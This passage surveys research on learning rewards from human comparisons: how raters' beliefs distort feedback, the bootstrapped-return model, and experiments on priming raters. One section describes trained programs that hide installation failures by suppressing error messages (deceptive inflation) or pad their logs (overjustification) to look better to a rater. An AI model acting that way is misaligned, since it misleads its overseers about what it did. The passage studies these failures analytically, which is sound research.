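Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how far they could shift people's answers in the delivery game. Showing participants each segment's partial return, or its regret, moved their answers towards that measure, as did teaching them to calculate it. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect in that version of the game. Only nine people answered each version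 of the question, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

The researchers see this as an opportunity for developers to word questions to suit the formula. Since they taught participants the rewards, they assume that the questions changed only how people turned those rewards into answers. But closer agreement with a formula isn't always an improvement. People who learned to judge by partial return followed it more closely, yet the program inferred worse rewards from their answers, which the researchers attribute to the limits on what partial return can reveal. Outside the laboratory, nobody has taught raters what to want, so a developer can't check whether a new question has changed how they answer or what they prefer.

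Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore favour treating human judgements as survey measurements, not as direct observations of stable preferences. Much of the objection still stands on this view, but comparisons can be informative if their results hold up when researchers change the wording, the order and the sample, though a preference that disappears under such changes is a poor basis for a reward.

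### Whether preference is the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even stable, accurately measured preferences would be the wrong target. A preference records that somebody ranked one option above another, but not whether they did so out of kindness, habit or fear. They also argue that some values can't be traded against each other on a single scale. Somebody choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may find neither better, and a slightly higher salary in medicine may not settle the choice, as it would if the two careers were exactly equal.

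Christiano and colleagues discard pairs that a person can't compare, and Knox and colleagues exclude answers of "can't tell", so these cases are missing from the comparison data. The reward model still scores both options, and a program that picks the higher score makes a choice that the person couldn't make. Keeping these answers and letting the agent ask or defer would partly address the objection.

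Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects have agreed on. Developers can partly do this with comparisons, by asking raters which response better meets a standard instead of which one they like. But raters have to interpret the standard, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people judging responses by principles such as helpfulness and honesty use a good deal of discretion and often disagree. Raters also still need a model of the environment. To compare two pieces of medical advice by the standards of a good doctor, for example, they have to predict what will happen to a patient who follows each one.

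## Preference models that include the human's beliefs

Such a prediction may be wrong. The agent should then correct the prediction but keep the standard by which the rater judged, which it can do only if its preference model separates the two. Partial return leaves predictions out, and regret assumes that they are correct. Marklund and Van Roy propose a score with its own term for predictions, the bootstrapped return:

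$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_n).$$

The sum is the segment's partial return, and $V(s_n)$ is the rater's estimate of the reward still to come after the segment's last state. This estimate may be badly wrong. The scores go into the Bradley–Terry rule as before, and the agent fits both $r$ and $V$ to the rater's answers. When it plans, it uses only $r$ and its own model of the dynamics.

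In one example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. One segment takes a single step to the left end of the grid, and another takes two steps by a different route. Partial return always favours the shorter segment. A rater who sees the left end as a dead end prefers the longer segment, but a rater who believes that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers the shorter one. If the grid does not wrap round, an agent that assumes preferences are based on regret has to infer a large reward on the left to explain the second rater's preference. An agent that uses bootstrapped return can instead assign the left end a high $V$ without changing the rewards.

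Similarly, a chess rater who only wants to win will often prefer segments in which the opponent loses the queen. The agent should learn that the rater wants to win and expects capturing the queen to help. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same choice model because it lets choices depend on anticipated rewards as well as realised ones.

### What a rater sees that a walker doesn't

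Suppose the rater shares the frightened walker's belief that the last step of the edge path carries a 10 per cent risk of a fall. Arriving at the goal is worth 10 and a fall is worth −97, so after two steps along the edge the rater expects a further $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 97 = -1.7$. The scores for the first two steps of each route are:

| First two steps of | Partial return | Rater's estimate of what follows | Bootstrapped return |
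|---|---|---|---|
| Edge path | −2 | −1.7 | −3.7 |
| Detour | −2 | 5 | 3 |

The rater prefers the detour 99.9 per cent of the time. An agent that assumes partial return must infer that the total reward for the two edge steps is 6.7 lower than for the two detour steps. An agent that assumes regret, and knows the edge is safe, infers the same penalty of 10.7 as before. An agent that assumes bootstrapped return can keep the reward for each step at −1 and attribute the rater's fear to a value estimate of −1.7, where the true value is 9. It then discards that estimate, plans with the step rewards and the goal, and takes the edge path.

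This one comparison does not guarantee that the agent reaches the right conclusion, because it shows only that the totals differ by 6.7. Suppose the rater then compares the last step of each route, both ending at the goal. Both steps score $-1 + 10 = 9$, so a rater who fears the edge chooses each half the time. A rater who knows the edge is safe but dislikes the edge route's last step by 10.7 would almost always choose the detour's last step.

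Observing more walks cannot separate these two explanations, because the walker has to choose before finding out whether the step ends in a fall. The rater judges afterwards and can see that nobody fell, so Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may require weaker assumptions with comparisons than with demonstrations. The rater still has to accept what the segment shows. A rater who marks the crossing down as reckless even though it ended well isn't following this model.

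### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy support the model with two axioms about a rater's preferences. They call a probability distribution over endless trajectories a lottery, and assume the following:

- Some reward function represents the person's preferences between lotteries. The person prefers the lottery with the higher expected total reward, as the discount factor approaches 1.
- The person has one picture of how the future unfolds, consisting of a policy and some dynamics. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with it and continues according to this picture.

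The person's model of the process can be false, but the long-run share of time they expect the process to spend in each state must not depend on its starting state.

If these axioms hold, then by the Alignment Theorem there is a pair $(r, V)$ whose bootstrapped returns rank all segments as the person does. For every such pair, $r$ also ranks all lotteries as the person does. These include the lotteries that the true dynamics produce, so an agent that knows the true dynamics can use $r$ to find the policy the person would want, even if the person's beliefs about the dynamics are wrong.

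The proof relies on segments that end in the same state. Their $V$ terms cancel, so preferences between them depend only on the rewards. To measure a step's reward, the proof compares a long run of that step with long runs that mix the best and worst steps. If the reward lies 70 per cent of the way from worst to best, the run is preferred to a mixture with 60 per cent best steps, but a mixture with 80 per cent is preferred to the run. The mixtures serve the same purpose as von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, with frequencies over time in place of probabilities.

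The theorem determines the reward only up to a positive scale and an added constant, neither of which matters in a process that never ends. The constant can depend on the person's beliefs. If a person expects a robot to reach a goal and then earn a reward of 1 per step there forever, one pair of reward function and beliefs that fits their answers gives the goal a reward of 0 and every other state a reward of −1.

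The theorem also assumes that the person can compare any sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones, whereas real comparisons cover far fewer sequences. The proof requires segments in which every possible step leads to the same state, so a rater might have to judge a walker who jumps from the start to the goal.

### Simulations and other ways of judging

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated raters. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One rater had accurate beliefs about the walls. The other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all four corners. The raters compared short segments of random movement that ended in different squares.

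The program recovered the same reward function from both raters, although their answers differed. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for learning 25 rewards and 25 value estimates, given that Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for an Atari game. Learning was even slower when the researchers multiplied the rater's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8, because differences in $V$ then outweighed differences in reward. Showing only segments with the same final state removed this problem and sped up learning.

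People may not judge by bootstrapped return, so the paper works out whether unlimited comparisons would still give a reward that matches the person's preferences. In the table's rows about regret, the agent knows the true dynamics.

| How people really judge | Agent assumes partial return | Agent assumes regret | Agent assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
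| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

An agent that assumes bootstrapped return can also learn from preferences based on partial return, which is the special case where $V$ is zero everywhere. But an agent that assumes partial return can misinterpret preferences based on bootstrapped return, even when the rater's beliefs are correct. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and leads to a state with a value of 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with a value of −1. Their bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the rater picks the first action 82 per cent of the time. If the agent assumes partial return and sees this pair often enough, it wrongly concludes that the first action has the higher reward.

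The separation of reward from belief fails when the rater judges by regret and has false beliefs. A frightened rater who judges by regret assigns a regret of 6.7 to the first step along the edge and 0 to every other step. A program that fits bootstrapped return can match these answers perfectly with a reward of −6.7 for that first step, 0 for the rest, and $V = 0$. It then takes the detour and loses 4, the same as if it did not model beliefs.

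The method's usefulness thus depends on how people judge, and the evidence does not settle this. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted answers better than partial return did, but they had taught their participants the rules of the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the same data also supported a variant of bootstrapped return that subtracts the value of the initial state and assumes that the rater knows the dynamics and expects optimal behaviour from then on. They left bootstrapped return itself to future work.

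A rater's estimate of what happens next also depends on how well they expect the agent to behave. Dandekar and colleagues propose that preferences also depend on what raters believe the agent can do. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a preference model between partial return and regret, which includes a version of the Q-function but requires the rater to understand only the dynamics that arise under the policy they are judging. The regret model requires raters to understand more than this, but a false belief about what happens under the judged policy would still mislead the agent.

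### Where the separation breaks down

The theorem requires the rater's beliefs about the future to be the same whichever segment they see, but a segment can change those beliefs. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rock on the edge path is permanently loose. Each segment shows a complete walk, after which the walker returns to the start for one more. If the rater sees a safe crossing of the edge, they know the rock is firm and value the next walk at 7. If they see the detour, they still value the next walk at 3. Adding the value of the walk shown gives $7 + 7 = 14$ for the edge and $3 + 3 = 6$ for the detour.

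Both segments end at the start, so the agent's $V$ terms cancel and the agent attributes the whole difference of 8 to the rewards. The true difference in rewards is 4, so the agent overvalues the edge path by 4 because it counts what the rater learned from the path as reward. If a bridge later shortens the detour and raises the detour's value to 8, the agent still values the edge path at 11 and takes it, even though the detour is better. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to a rater who is uncertain about the dynamics and learns from each segment.

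The long-run condition excludes some ordinary beliefs too, such as the belief that one mistake can never be undone. Suppose a rater thinks that a robot will stay forever in whichever of two rooms it enters, earning 1 per step in the first and 0 in the second. The rater then prefers any segment that ends in the first room to any that ends in the second, whatever the robot earned on the way. No pair $(r, V)$ can represent this preference. If $V$ is 100 higher for the first room, the model predicts that the rater will prefer a segment ending in the second room once it has earned over 100 more. A large gap in $V$ might fit short segments well enough, but the theorem no longer guarantees the reward. The walker example meets the condition if falling and reaching the goal both lead to the same final state, where nothing more happens.

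The choice of segments matters as well. Take a potential $\Phi$, add $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for each step, and subtract $\Phi$ from the rater's value estimates. The new score is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] + V(s_n) - \Phi(s_n) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If all segments start in the same state, every score changes by the same amount, so the predicted answers don't change. When each action has only one possible outcome, as on the walker's two routes, the agent can include the extra terms in $r(s, a)$. It then can't tell the plain reward from the one that gives the bench a potential of 5, just as with demonstrations in a single environment. Segments that start on the bench would let the agent tell them apart, because those segments score 5 lower under the shaped reward.

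The term $\Phi(s_0)$ also cancels if the two segments in each pair share a starting state, even if that state differs from pair to pair. This is true of comparisons between a language model's responses, because both responses continue the same conversation. The responses also usually end before their consequences occur, so the agent gets information only about the sum of a response's reward and the rater's estimate of its consequences.

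Longer segments would help in the computer repair example. Suppose the rater sees each repair after somebody has run it, and both worked. The rater then values the short repair at 10 and the long one at 8, because the long one takes effort to read. The agent can combine these values with the real success rates, which are 50 per cent for the short repair and 80 per cent for the long one. The short repair has an expected value of 5. The long one has an expected value of 6.4 if the reading effort matters only when the repair works, or 6 if it always matters. Either way, the agent recommends the long repair, although the rater's mistaken forecast favoured the short one.

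### Raters who see only part of what happened

This remedy works only if the rater can see what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who can't. Let $\xi$ be a full sequence of states, $G(\xi)$ its total reward, and $o$ what the rater observes of it. The rater has a belief $B(\xi \mid o)$ about what really happened, and judges by the expected total:

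$$G_B(o) = \sum_{\xi} B(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi), \qquad P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[G_B(o_1) - G_B(o_2)]\right)}.$$

A standard program is designed as if the rater saw everything. If a given sequence always produces the same observation, the program learns to maximise $G_B$, which measures how good the behaviour looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

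The main example is a program that installs software and leaves a log for the rater. It has already installed a driver, which is worth 1, and can now stop or try to install a second package. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. The program can also suppress error messages. A failure then leaves no trace in the log and is worth −6, because the rater dislikes hidden failures. If only the driver appears in the log, the program may have stopped or hidden a failure.

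The table gives the true and apparent values of each policy in two cases. In the first, the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees only the driver in the log suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.5. In the second, the installation works 10 per cent of the time, and the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.9.

| Policy after installing the driver | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
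|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install with normal messages | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the policy that suppresses errors, which looks better than honest installation by 1 but is worse by 0.5. This incentive disappears only if the rater suspects a hidden failure with a probability above $5/6$. In the second case, the best policy is to stop, but stopping looks like a hidden failure to the rater. Training instead selects an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because its failures are visible.

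Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and the rater overestimates its reward by more on average. They call the second failure overjustification. The rater underestimates the learned policy's reward by less than the best policy's, but the learned policy earns less actual reward. In a simpler case of overjustification, a program prints a long log that the rater doesn't want to read, to show that an installation worked. Neither definition requires the program to intend to mislead anyone.

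They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal and the optimal policy does not look optimal. The reason is simple bookkeeping. For any policy,

$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{average overestimation} - \text{average underestimation}.$$

If a learned policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger than the same gap for the best policy. This means the human overestimates the learned policy more, or underestimates it less, than they do the best policy.

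The result depends on the rater's belief staying the same while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues show that the gap disappears if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about the true dynamics, but they consider these assumptions unrealistic. A rater who discovers a few hidden failures will presumably become more suspicious, but too much suspicion caused the problem in the second case.

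### What remains unknown when the belief is known

An agent that knows $B$ can account for it when interpreting the rater's answers. Even with unlimited comparisons, the agent can then determine $G$ only up to a constant and changes that average to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. This ambiguity resembles next-state redistribution, with the rater's belief in place of the dynamics.

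In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program suppressed errors. If the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely, a reward of 10 for either kind of success fits the rater's answers as well as a reward of 0 for a normal success and 20 for one with errors suppressed. Under the second set of rewards, if the installation has an even chance of success, suppressing errors has an expected reward of 8 and installing normally has one of −1.5. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best in the same environment.

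In four simulated tests, a program that ignored the rater's limited view never found the best policy, while one that knew the rater's belief found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the rater's answers still left the returns ambiguous in that test. With the long log, the answers determine the returns up to a constant.

They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results about false dynamics, but the bound on the error grows with the size of the true returns. When those returns are large, a small error in the assumed belief can still cause a large error in the inferred returns.

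Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining this approach with bootstrapped return. A rater would then add the partial return to the estimate of what follows and average the sum over everything that might have happened. Such a model could represent errors about both the past and the future, but the agent would have more to estimate, and the rater would no longer see the outcomes that distinguish fear from dislike.

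### Beliefs about features

Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of states on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security flaw. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is really present, $\epsilon(o)$ how strongly the rater believes it is present, and $w$ how much the rater likes each feature. Then

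$$\text{true value} = \lambda(\xi) \cdot w, \qquad \text{rating} = \epsilon(o) \cdot w.$$

One example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. An agent that knew about this belief could attribute the feedback to grasping, which the raters wanted, rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

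If the agent knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, it can find $w$ by solving linear equations. In one example, four ratings of children's stories are enough to determine how much a child likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The ratings determine the true value of every possible behaviour if each behaviour's real features are a weighted sum of the features the rater believed the examples had. When there are no restrictions on what the rater may like, this condition is also necessary.

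The condition can fail if a rater overlooks something. Suppose a rater gives 1 to a valid program because they miss its security flaw. The agent learns that validity is worth 1 but learns nothing about flaws, so even a reward that favours them fits the rating. If the rater then notices a flaw in another valid program and rates that program −9, the agent can infer that a flaw is worth −10, and that the first program is also worth −9 despite its rating of 1. The agent can therefore still infer the rater's preferences when the rater misreads some examples, as long as the rater understands others that show the same feature.

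For this calculation, the agent must know which flaw the rater noticed. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of the features people use or an exact model of their beliefs. They prove that the agent can instead use a model that covers the true one, meaning that the covering model can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true model allows. If the ratings leave no ambiguity under the covering model, the agent infers the correct values. But a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one, so the agent may need many more ratings if the model is very flexible.

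One paper proposes building a model of the human's beliefs from the internal representations of a large AI model. Research on sparse autoencoders, which translate these representations into features that people can interpret, gives some reason to think that a suitable translation exists. The translation would also have to reproduce people's mistakes, such as believing that an object was grasped when it wasn't. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper contains no experiments.

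The agent's own errors about hidden states cause a similar problem, because the agent can attribute the human's correct judgement to features that were not there. These errors limit the accuracy of the inferred reward in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*.

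## Experiments on whether beliefs change feedback

All of these preference models assume that raters' beliefs affect their answers. Researchers had long assumed this about feedback on sequences of decisions without testing it. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested it in a randomised trial by changing what people believed about the ground under an agent. Dandekar and colleagues ran an experiment on a related belief, about how well the agent will act.

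### Safe ground or slippery ground

Shaheen and colleagues asked 211 people to help plan a journey for a character called Elfie, who wants to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Each of the 20 maps had 72 squares and 12 to 25 holes. For every map, the researchers computed the best policy for two versions of the game. Elfie never slips in the stable version, but in the slippery version, when she is on a square next to a hole, she slips towards it a third of the time. The best route runs past the holes in the stable version and goes round them in the slippery one.

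Participants first learned the goal and saw pictures of dry grass and ice. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to maps with one of these backgrounds, and measured how risky the person thought the edges were and what route they would draw unprompted. Next, each person read a randomly assigned announcement. One version told people to relax because the ground was stable and the edges were completely safe. The other told them to be careful because the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The goal was the same in both versions.

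After the announcement, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, from 1 to 5. They then gave three types of feedback, in random order, with five maps for each:

- In the comparison game, they picked one of two routes, one drawn from the stable policy and one from the slippery policy, with some noise.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a proposed route to change it.
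- In the intervention game, they placed up to five obstacles, and each one made Elfie keep her route up to that point and plan the rest again.

The researchers needed one measure that would work for all three games. They used dynamic time warping, which matches up the points of two routes and adds the distances between them, so that similar routes get a low total. If $d_{\text{stable}}$ and $d_{\text{slippery}}$ are a participant's average distances from the two kinds of computed route, the score is

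$$\frac{d_{\text{stable}} + (125 - d_{\text{slippery}})}{2},$$

where 125 is the distance between a straight route and one that hugs the perimeter of the map. A high score means that the person's feedback favours routes suited to slippery ground. The researchers rescaled the scores so that one unit is one standard deviation.

### What mediation analysis adds

A comparison of the two announcements would show whether the words changed the feedback, but not whether they did so by changing beliefs. Mediation analysis tries to separate the two. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* gives the example of a health programme that changes what people think others eat, which then changes what they eat themselves. In the trial, the announcement $X$ may change the perceived risk $M$, and the perceived risk may change the feedback $Y$. Leaving out the baseline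 measurements and other controls, the analysis fits two equations:

$$M = aX + \text{error}, \qquad Y = bM + c'X + \text{error}.$$

The product $ab$ is the indirect effect, the part of the announcement's influence that passes through perceived risk. The direct effect $c'$ is the rest. In the table, a negative effect on feedback means that the safe announcement shifted feedback towards routes along the edge, relative to the danger announcement.

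| Effect | Grass background | Ice background |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement on perceived risk, $a$ | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Perceived risk on feedback, $b$ | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, $ab$ | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for $ab$ | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect, $c'$ | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Neither interval includes zero, so on both backgrounds the data support an indirect effect through belief. The effect looks larger on grass, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.641 to 0.102, so it may be the same size on both.

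Shaheen and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the effects depended on the type of feedback. The trial might have missed a modest difference, but its results don't suggest that replacing comparisons with corrections would remove the influence of false beliefs.

The researchers did not infer a reward from the feedback, but the spurious-reward formula indicates what would happen if they did. A rater who fully believed in the slippery version would expect a one-in-three chance of losing 100 on each square beside a hole. A program that assumed the rater knew the ground was stable would have to explain the rater's fear of those squares with a penalty of roughly 33 on each, more than three times the value of the cookie.

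### How much of the effect is belief

The announcement's total effect, direct plus indirect, is about one standard deviation on each background. Perceived risk accounts for about 56 per cent of that effect on grass and 33 per cent on ice.

Part of that remainder may still reflect belief. A single answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what somebody thinks about a whole map, and when a mediator is measured crudely, some of its effect usually ends up in $c'$. Participants may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling people which route to choose, though "BE CAREFUL!" comes close to an instruction. The warning may even have made edges unpleasant to think about, which would have changed what people wanted as well as what they expected.

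The estimate of the indirect effect may be biased because the researchers could not randomise the ratings. They randomised the announcement, so they can be confident that it changed both the ratings and the feedback. But a cautious person may rate a slip as likely and also prefer long routes, without the first causing the second, and this would inflate $b$. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* describes a medical trial in which a moderate amount of unmeasured confounding would have been enough to reduce the indirect effect to zero.

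The baseline measurements help here, because a person who was cautious from the start should have shown it before the announcement. They can't account for differences that appeared afterwards, such as how seriously each person took the warning. Participants also gave their rating just before the games, so some may have chosen routes to match it.

The safest conclusion is that telling people something different about the dynamics changes their feedback a great deal, and that perceived risk probably accounts for a substantial part of the change. The exact share is much less certain.

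It is also unclear how far the result extends. The announcements were blunt and contradicted each other completely, whereas most real misconceptions are subtler. Nearly all participants (97 per cent) had ties to Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. This matters little for showing that beliefs can affect feedback, but more for estimating how strongly they affect the feedback of paid raters who do the work every day.

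Participants also never saw Elfie travel. The researchers left this out on purpose, since a single safe crossing could have changed the belief they wanted to hold fixed. Raters who watch recordings of real behaviour may correct their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching is always enough, because a nervous user may stop the agent before it tries the edge, and research on risk suggests that people often keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence.

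### Beliefs about how well the agent will act

A rater can understand the ground perfectly and still be wrong about who is walking on it. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge an action partly by what they think the agent is capable of doing next. Let $\pi_B$ be the policy that the rater believes the agent will follow. For two actions in the same state, the idea gives

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[Q^{\pi_B}(s, a_1) - Q^{\pi_B}(s, a_2)\right]\right)},$$

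where $Q^{\pi_B}(s, a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then behaving according to $\pi_B$. If the rater expects optimal behaviour, $Q^{\pi_B}$ equals $Q^{*}$ and the formula agrees with the regret model.

Their illustration also uses a cliff, and the walker example can be adapted to show the same idea. In the adapted version, a robot is on firm ground, but its controller steers it over the edge on 10 per cent of its attempts at the last step. The payoffs are the same as before, so the edge path is worth −3.7 and the detour is worth 3. A rater who knows about the fault prefers the detour 99.9 per cent of the time. A rater who assumes that the robot will act perfectly values the edge path at 7 and prefers it 98 per cent of the time. A robot trained on the second rater's answers takes the edge path, which is worth 6.7 less than the detour.

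The belief that misled everyone about the frightened walker is true of this robot. A rater training an agent with real limits can therefore be wrong to expect optimal behaviour. In the theory, the ideal rater's beliefs match what the agent can do.

Even when a rater's beliefs are ideal, preferences collected for a weak agent can go out of date when the agent improves. A program that interprets the first rater's answers with the regret formula infers a penalty of 10.7 for the edge, although the rater has nothing against edges. The penalty sends the faulty robot the right way, but if an engineer repairs the controller, the robot will keep taking the detour and lose 4 each time.

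### A limit on the loss

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater's mistaken beliefs can cost. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the rater's value for any action, compared with the value under the ideal beliefs. If the rater misjudges a single action, choosing wrongly costs at most $\delta$ each time the agent faces that choice. Adding up the discounted costs gives

$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}.$$

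They then state the same limit for raters who misjudge any number of actions. This limit is too small when a rater misjudges two actions in the same state in opposite directions. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between actions worth 0.3 and −0.3, and the rater thinks both are worth about 0 but slightly favours the worse one. Each error is about 0.3, so with $\gamma = 0.3$ the stated limit is $0.3 / 0.7 \approx 0.43$, but the agent loses 0.6.

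Each wrong choice can cost $2\delta$ in such a case, so the general limit should be

$$\frac{2\delta}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The problem also occurs at higher discount factors. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss from one wrong choice can't exceed the stated limit of $10\delta$, but making the same wrong choice at every second step can produce a loss of $2\delta / (1 - 0.81)$, or about $10.5\delta$. The main conclusion still holds after the correction, since the limit still shrinks to zero as the rater's beliefs approach the ideal ones.

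The researchers also ran simulations in grid worlds, where they could set both the agent's abilities and the rater's beliefs about them. It was often worse for a rater to assume that the agent would act optimally than to have beliefs that matched its abilities. Some combinations in their results table do not fit this pattern.

These exceptions don't contradict the theorem, which limits the loss from a false belief but allows the loss to be zero. For example, a rater who thinks the faulty robot strays 5 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10, values the edge path at 1.65 and still correctly prefers the detour. When answers are noisy and few, a false belief can even help if it exaggerates the difference between a good option and a bad one, because the rater then picks the good one more consistently.

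### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real people by asking participants for preferences about driving. They primed one group to expect a safe driver and another to expect an unsafe one, and gave a third group no priming. They recruited 259 people and analysed data from 46 in each group.

The answers of the two primed groups differed significantly ($p = 0.015$), with an effect size of 0.31 as measured by Cliff's delta. This statistic compares every member of one group with every member of the other. A value of 0.31 means that members of one group had the higher score 31 percentage points more often than members of the other, so the tendency is clear but the groups overlap a great deal.

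Neither primed group differed significantly from the unprimed one. The unprimed participants' beliefs may have fallen between those of the two primed groups, or the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference half as large as the one between those two. The study shows that people primed with opposite expectations can answer differently, but not that ordinary, unprimed raters give misleading answers because they misjudge the agent.

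The statistical evidence is also weaker than in the trial with Elfie. Three groups allow three comparisons, and a standard correction for that would require a $p$-value below 0.017, which 0.015 would only just satisfy. The analysis also excludes almost half of the people recruited, which could distort the comparison if one kind of priming made people more likely to be excluded.

An older experiment supports the general idea. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They told participants that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. The dog's behavior matched this description in the first two rounds, but in the third it always took a safe but unnecessarily long route.

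Participants rated each step on a scale from −50, a mild electric shock, to 50, praise and treats. The first step of the third round was the same for everyone, but its rating depended on how the dog had behaved before. It averaged 9.8 among people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 among those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good.

But these participants were teaching, and a teacher may praise a mediocre step because it is an improvement, so their ratings need not reflect what they expected the dog to do next. The experiment is similar to the later driving study, but no one seems to have replicated either the driving study or the trial with Elfie.

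### Informing raters

If raters' beliefs affect their feedback, a developer can try to correct those beliefs before collecting the feedback. Dandekar and colleagues propose first showing raters representative examples of the agent's behaviour. This takes less effort than estimating what each rater believes, and the developer doesn't need to know which mistakes the raters would otherwise make.

There have to be enough examples to show rare failures. If a developer picks ten recordings of the faulty robot on the edge path at random, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them shows a fall. A rater who sees ten safe crossings will become more confident in the mistaken belief that the robot is safe on that path. Stating the failure rate alongside the recordings would help, if somebody has measured it.

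Timing is a harder problem because the ideal beliefs are about what the agent will be able to do once it is trained, but raters give their answers while it is still learning. If they watch recordings of the agent while it is still clumsy, they may learn to favour cautious behaviour that the trained agent won't need. A developer could update the recordings as training proceeds and discard older answers, but would then have to collect more answers.

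Information about the agent may also change what raters think their task is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of. An introduction that emphasises the agent's weaknesses could encourage raters to teach the agent rather than just report their preferences.

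Training raters to follow a formula in one task may not change how they judge another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge by partial return or by regret in the delivery game, then asked for their preferences in a new game about a spaceship. The training in partial return carried over, but the training in regret did not, perhaps because learning a difficult measure and then a second game had tired people out. Raters can absorb facts about one agent more easily than a method of calculation, but those facts apply only to that agent.

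Raters can also judge after the consequences are known, as in the computer repair example. In *RLHS* (2025), the evaluator, a person or a language model, consults a chatbot and acts on its advice, for example by buying a product. Another model then simulates what happens, such as whether the product has the features the buyer needed, and the evaluator gives feedback after seeing the result. Because the simulation predicts the outcome instead of the evaluator, the feedback can reflect the simulation's errors rather than the evaluator's.

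All these methods give the developer influence over what raters say. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibrating raters' beliefs from manipulating their preferences. This distinction matters because the priming that separated the two groups in their experiment could also be used to get whichever answers a company wanted. For example, a company that wanted its cars to drive more boldly could show raters only its safest journeys.

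Those journeys may all be genuine and the selection could still bias the answers. A better test than accuracy is whether the developer would keep the same selection if it moved the answers in a direction they disliked. This would be easier to check if the developer fixed the rule for choosing examples before looking at any preferences. It would also help to keep a group of raters who receive no information, because their answers show how far the introduction has shifted everyone else's.

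Raters may still disagree after they receive correct information, and the developer should then accept the disagreement. A rater who knows that the repaired robot never falls but still prefers the detour probably dislikes the edge itself. Repeating the reassurance until the rater gives in would destroy the evidence of that preference.

### Language models as raters

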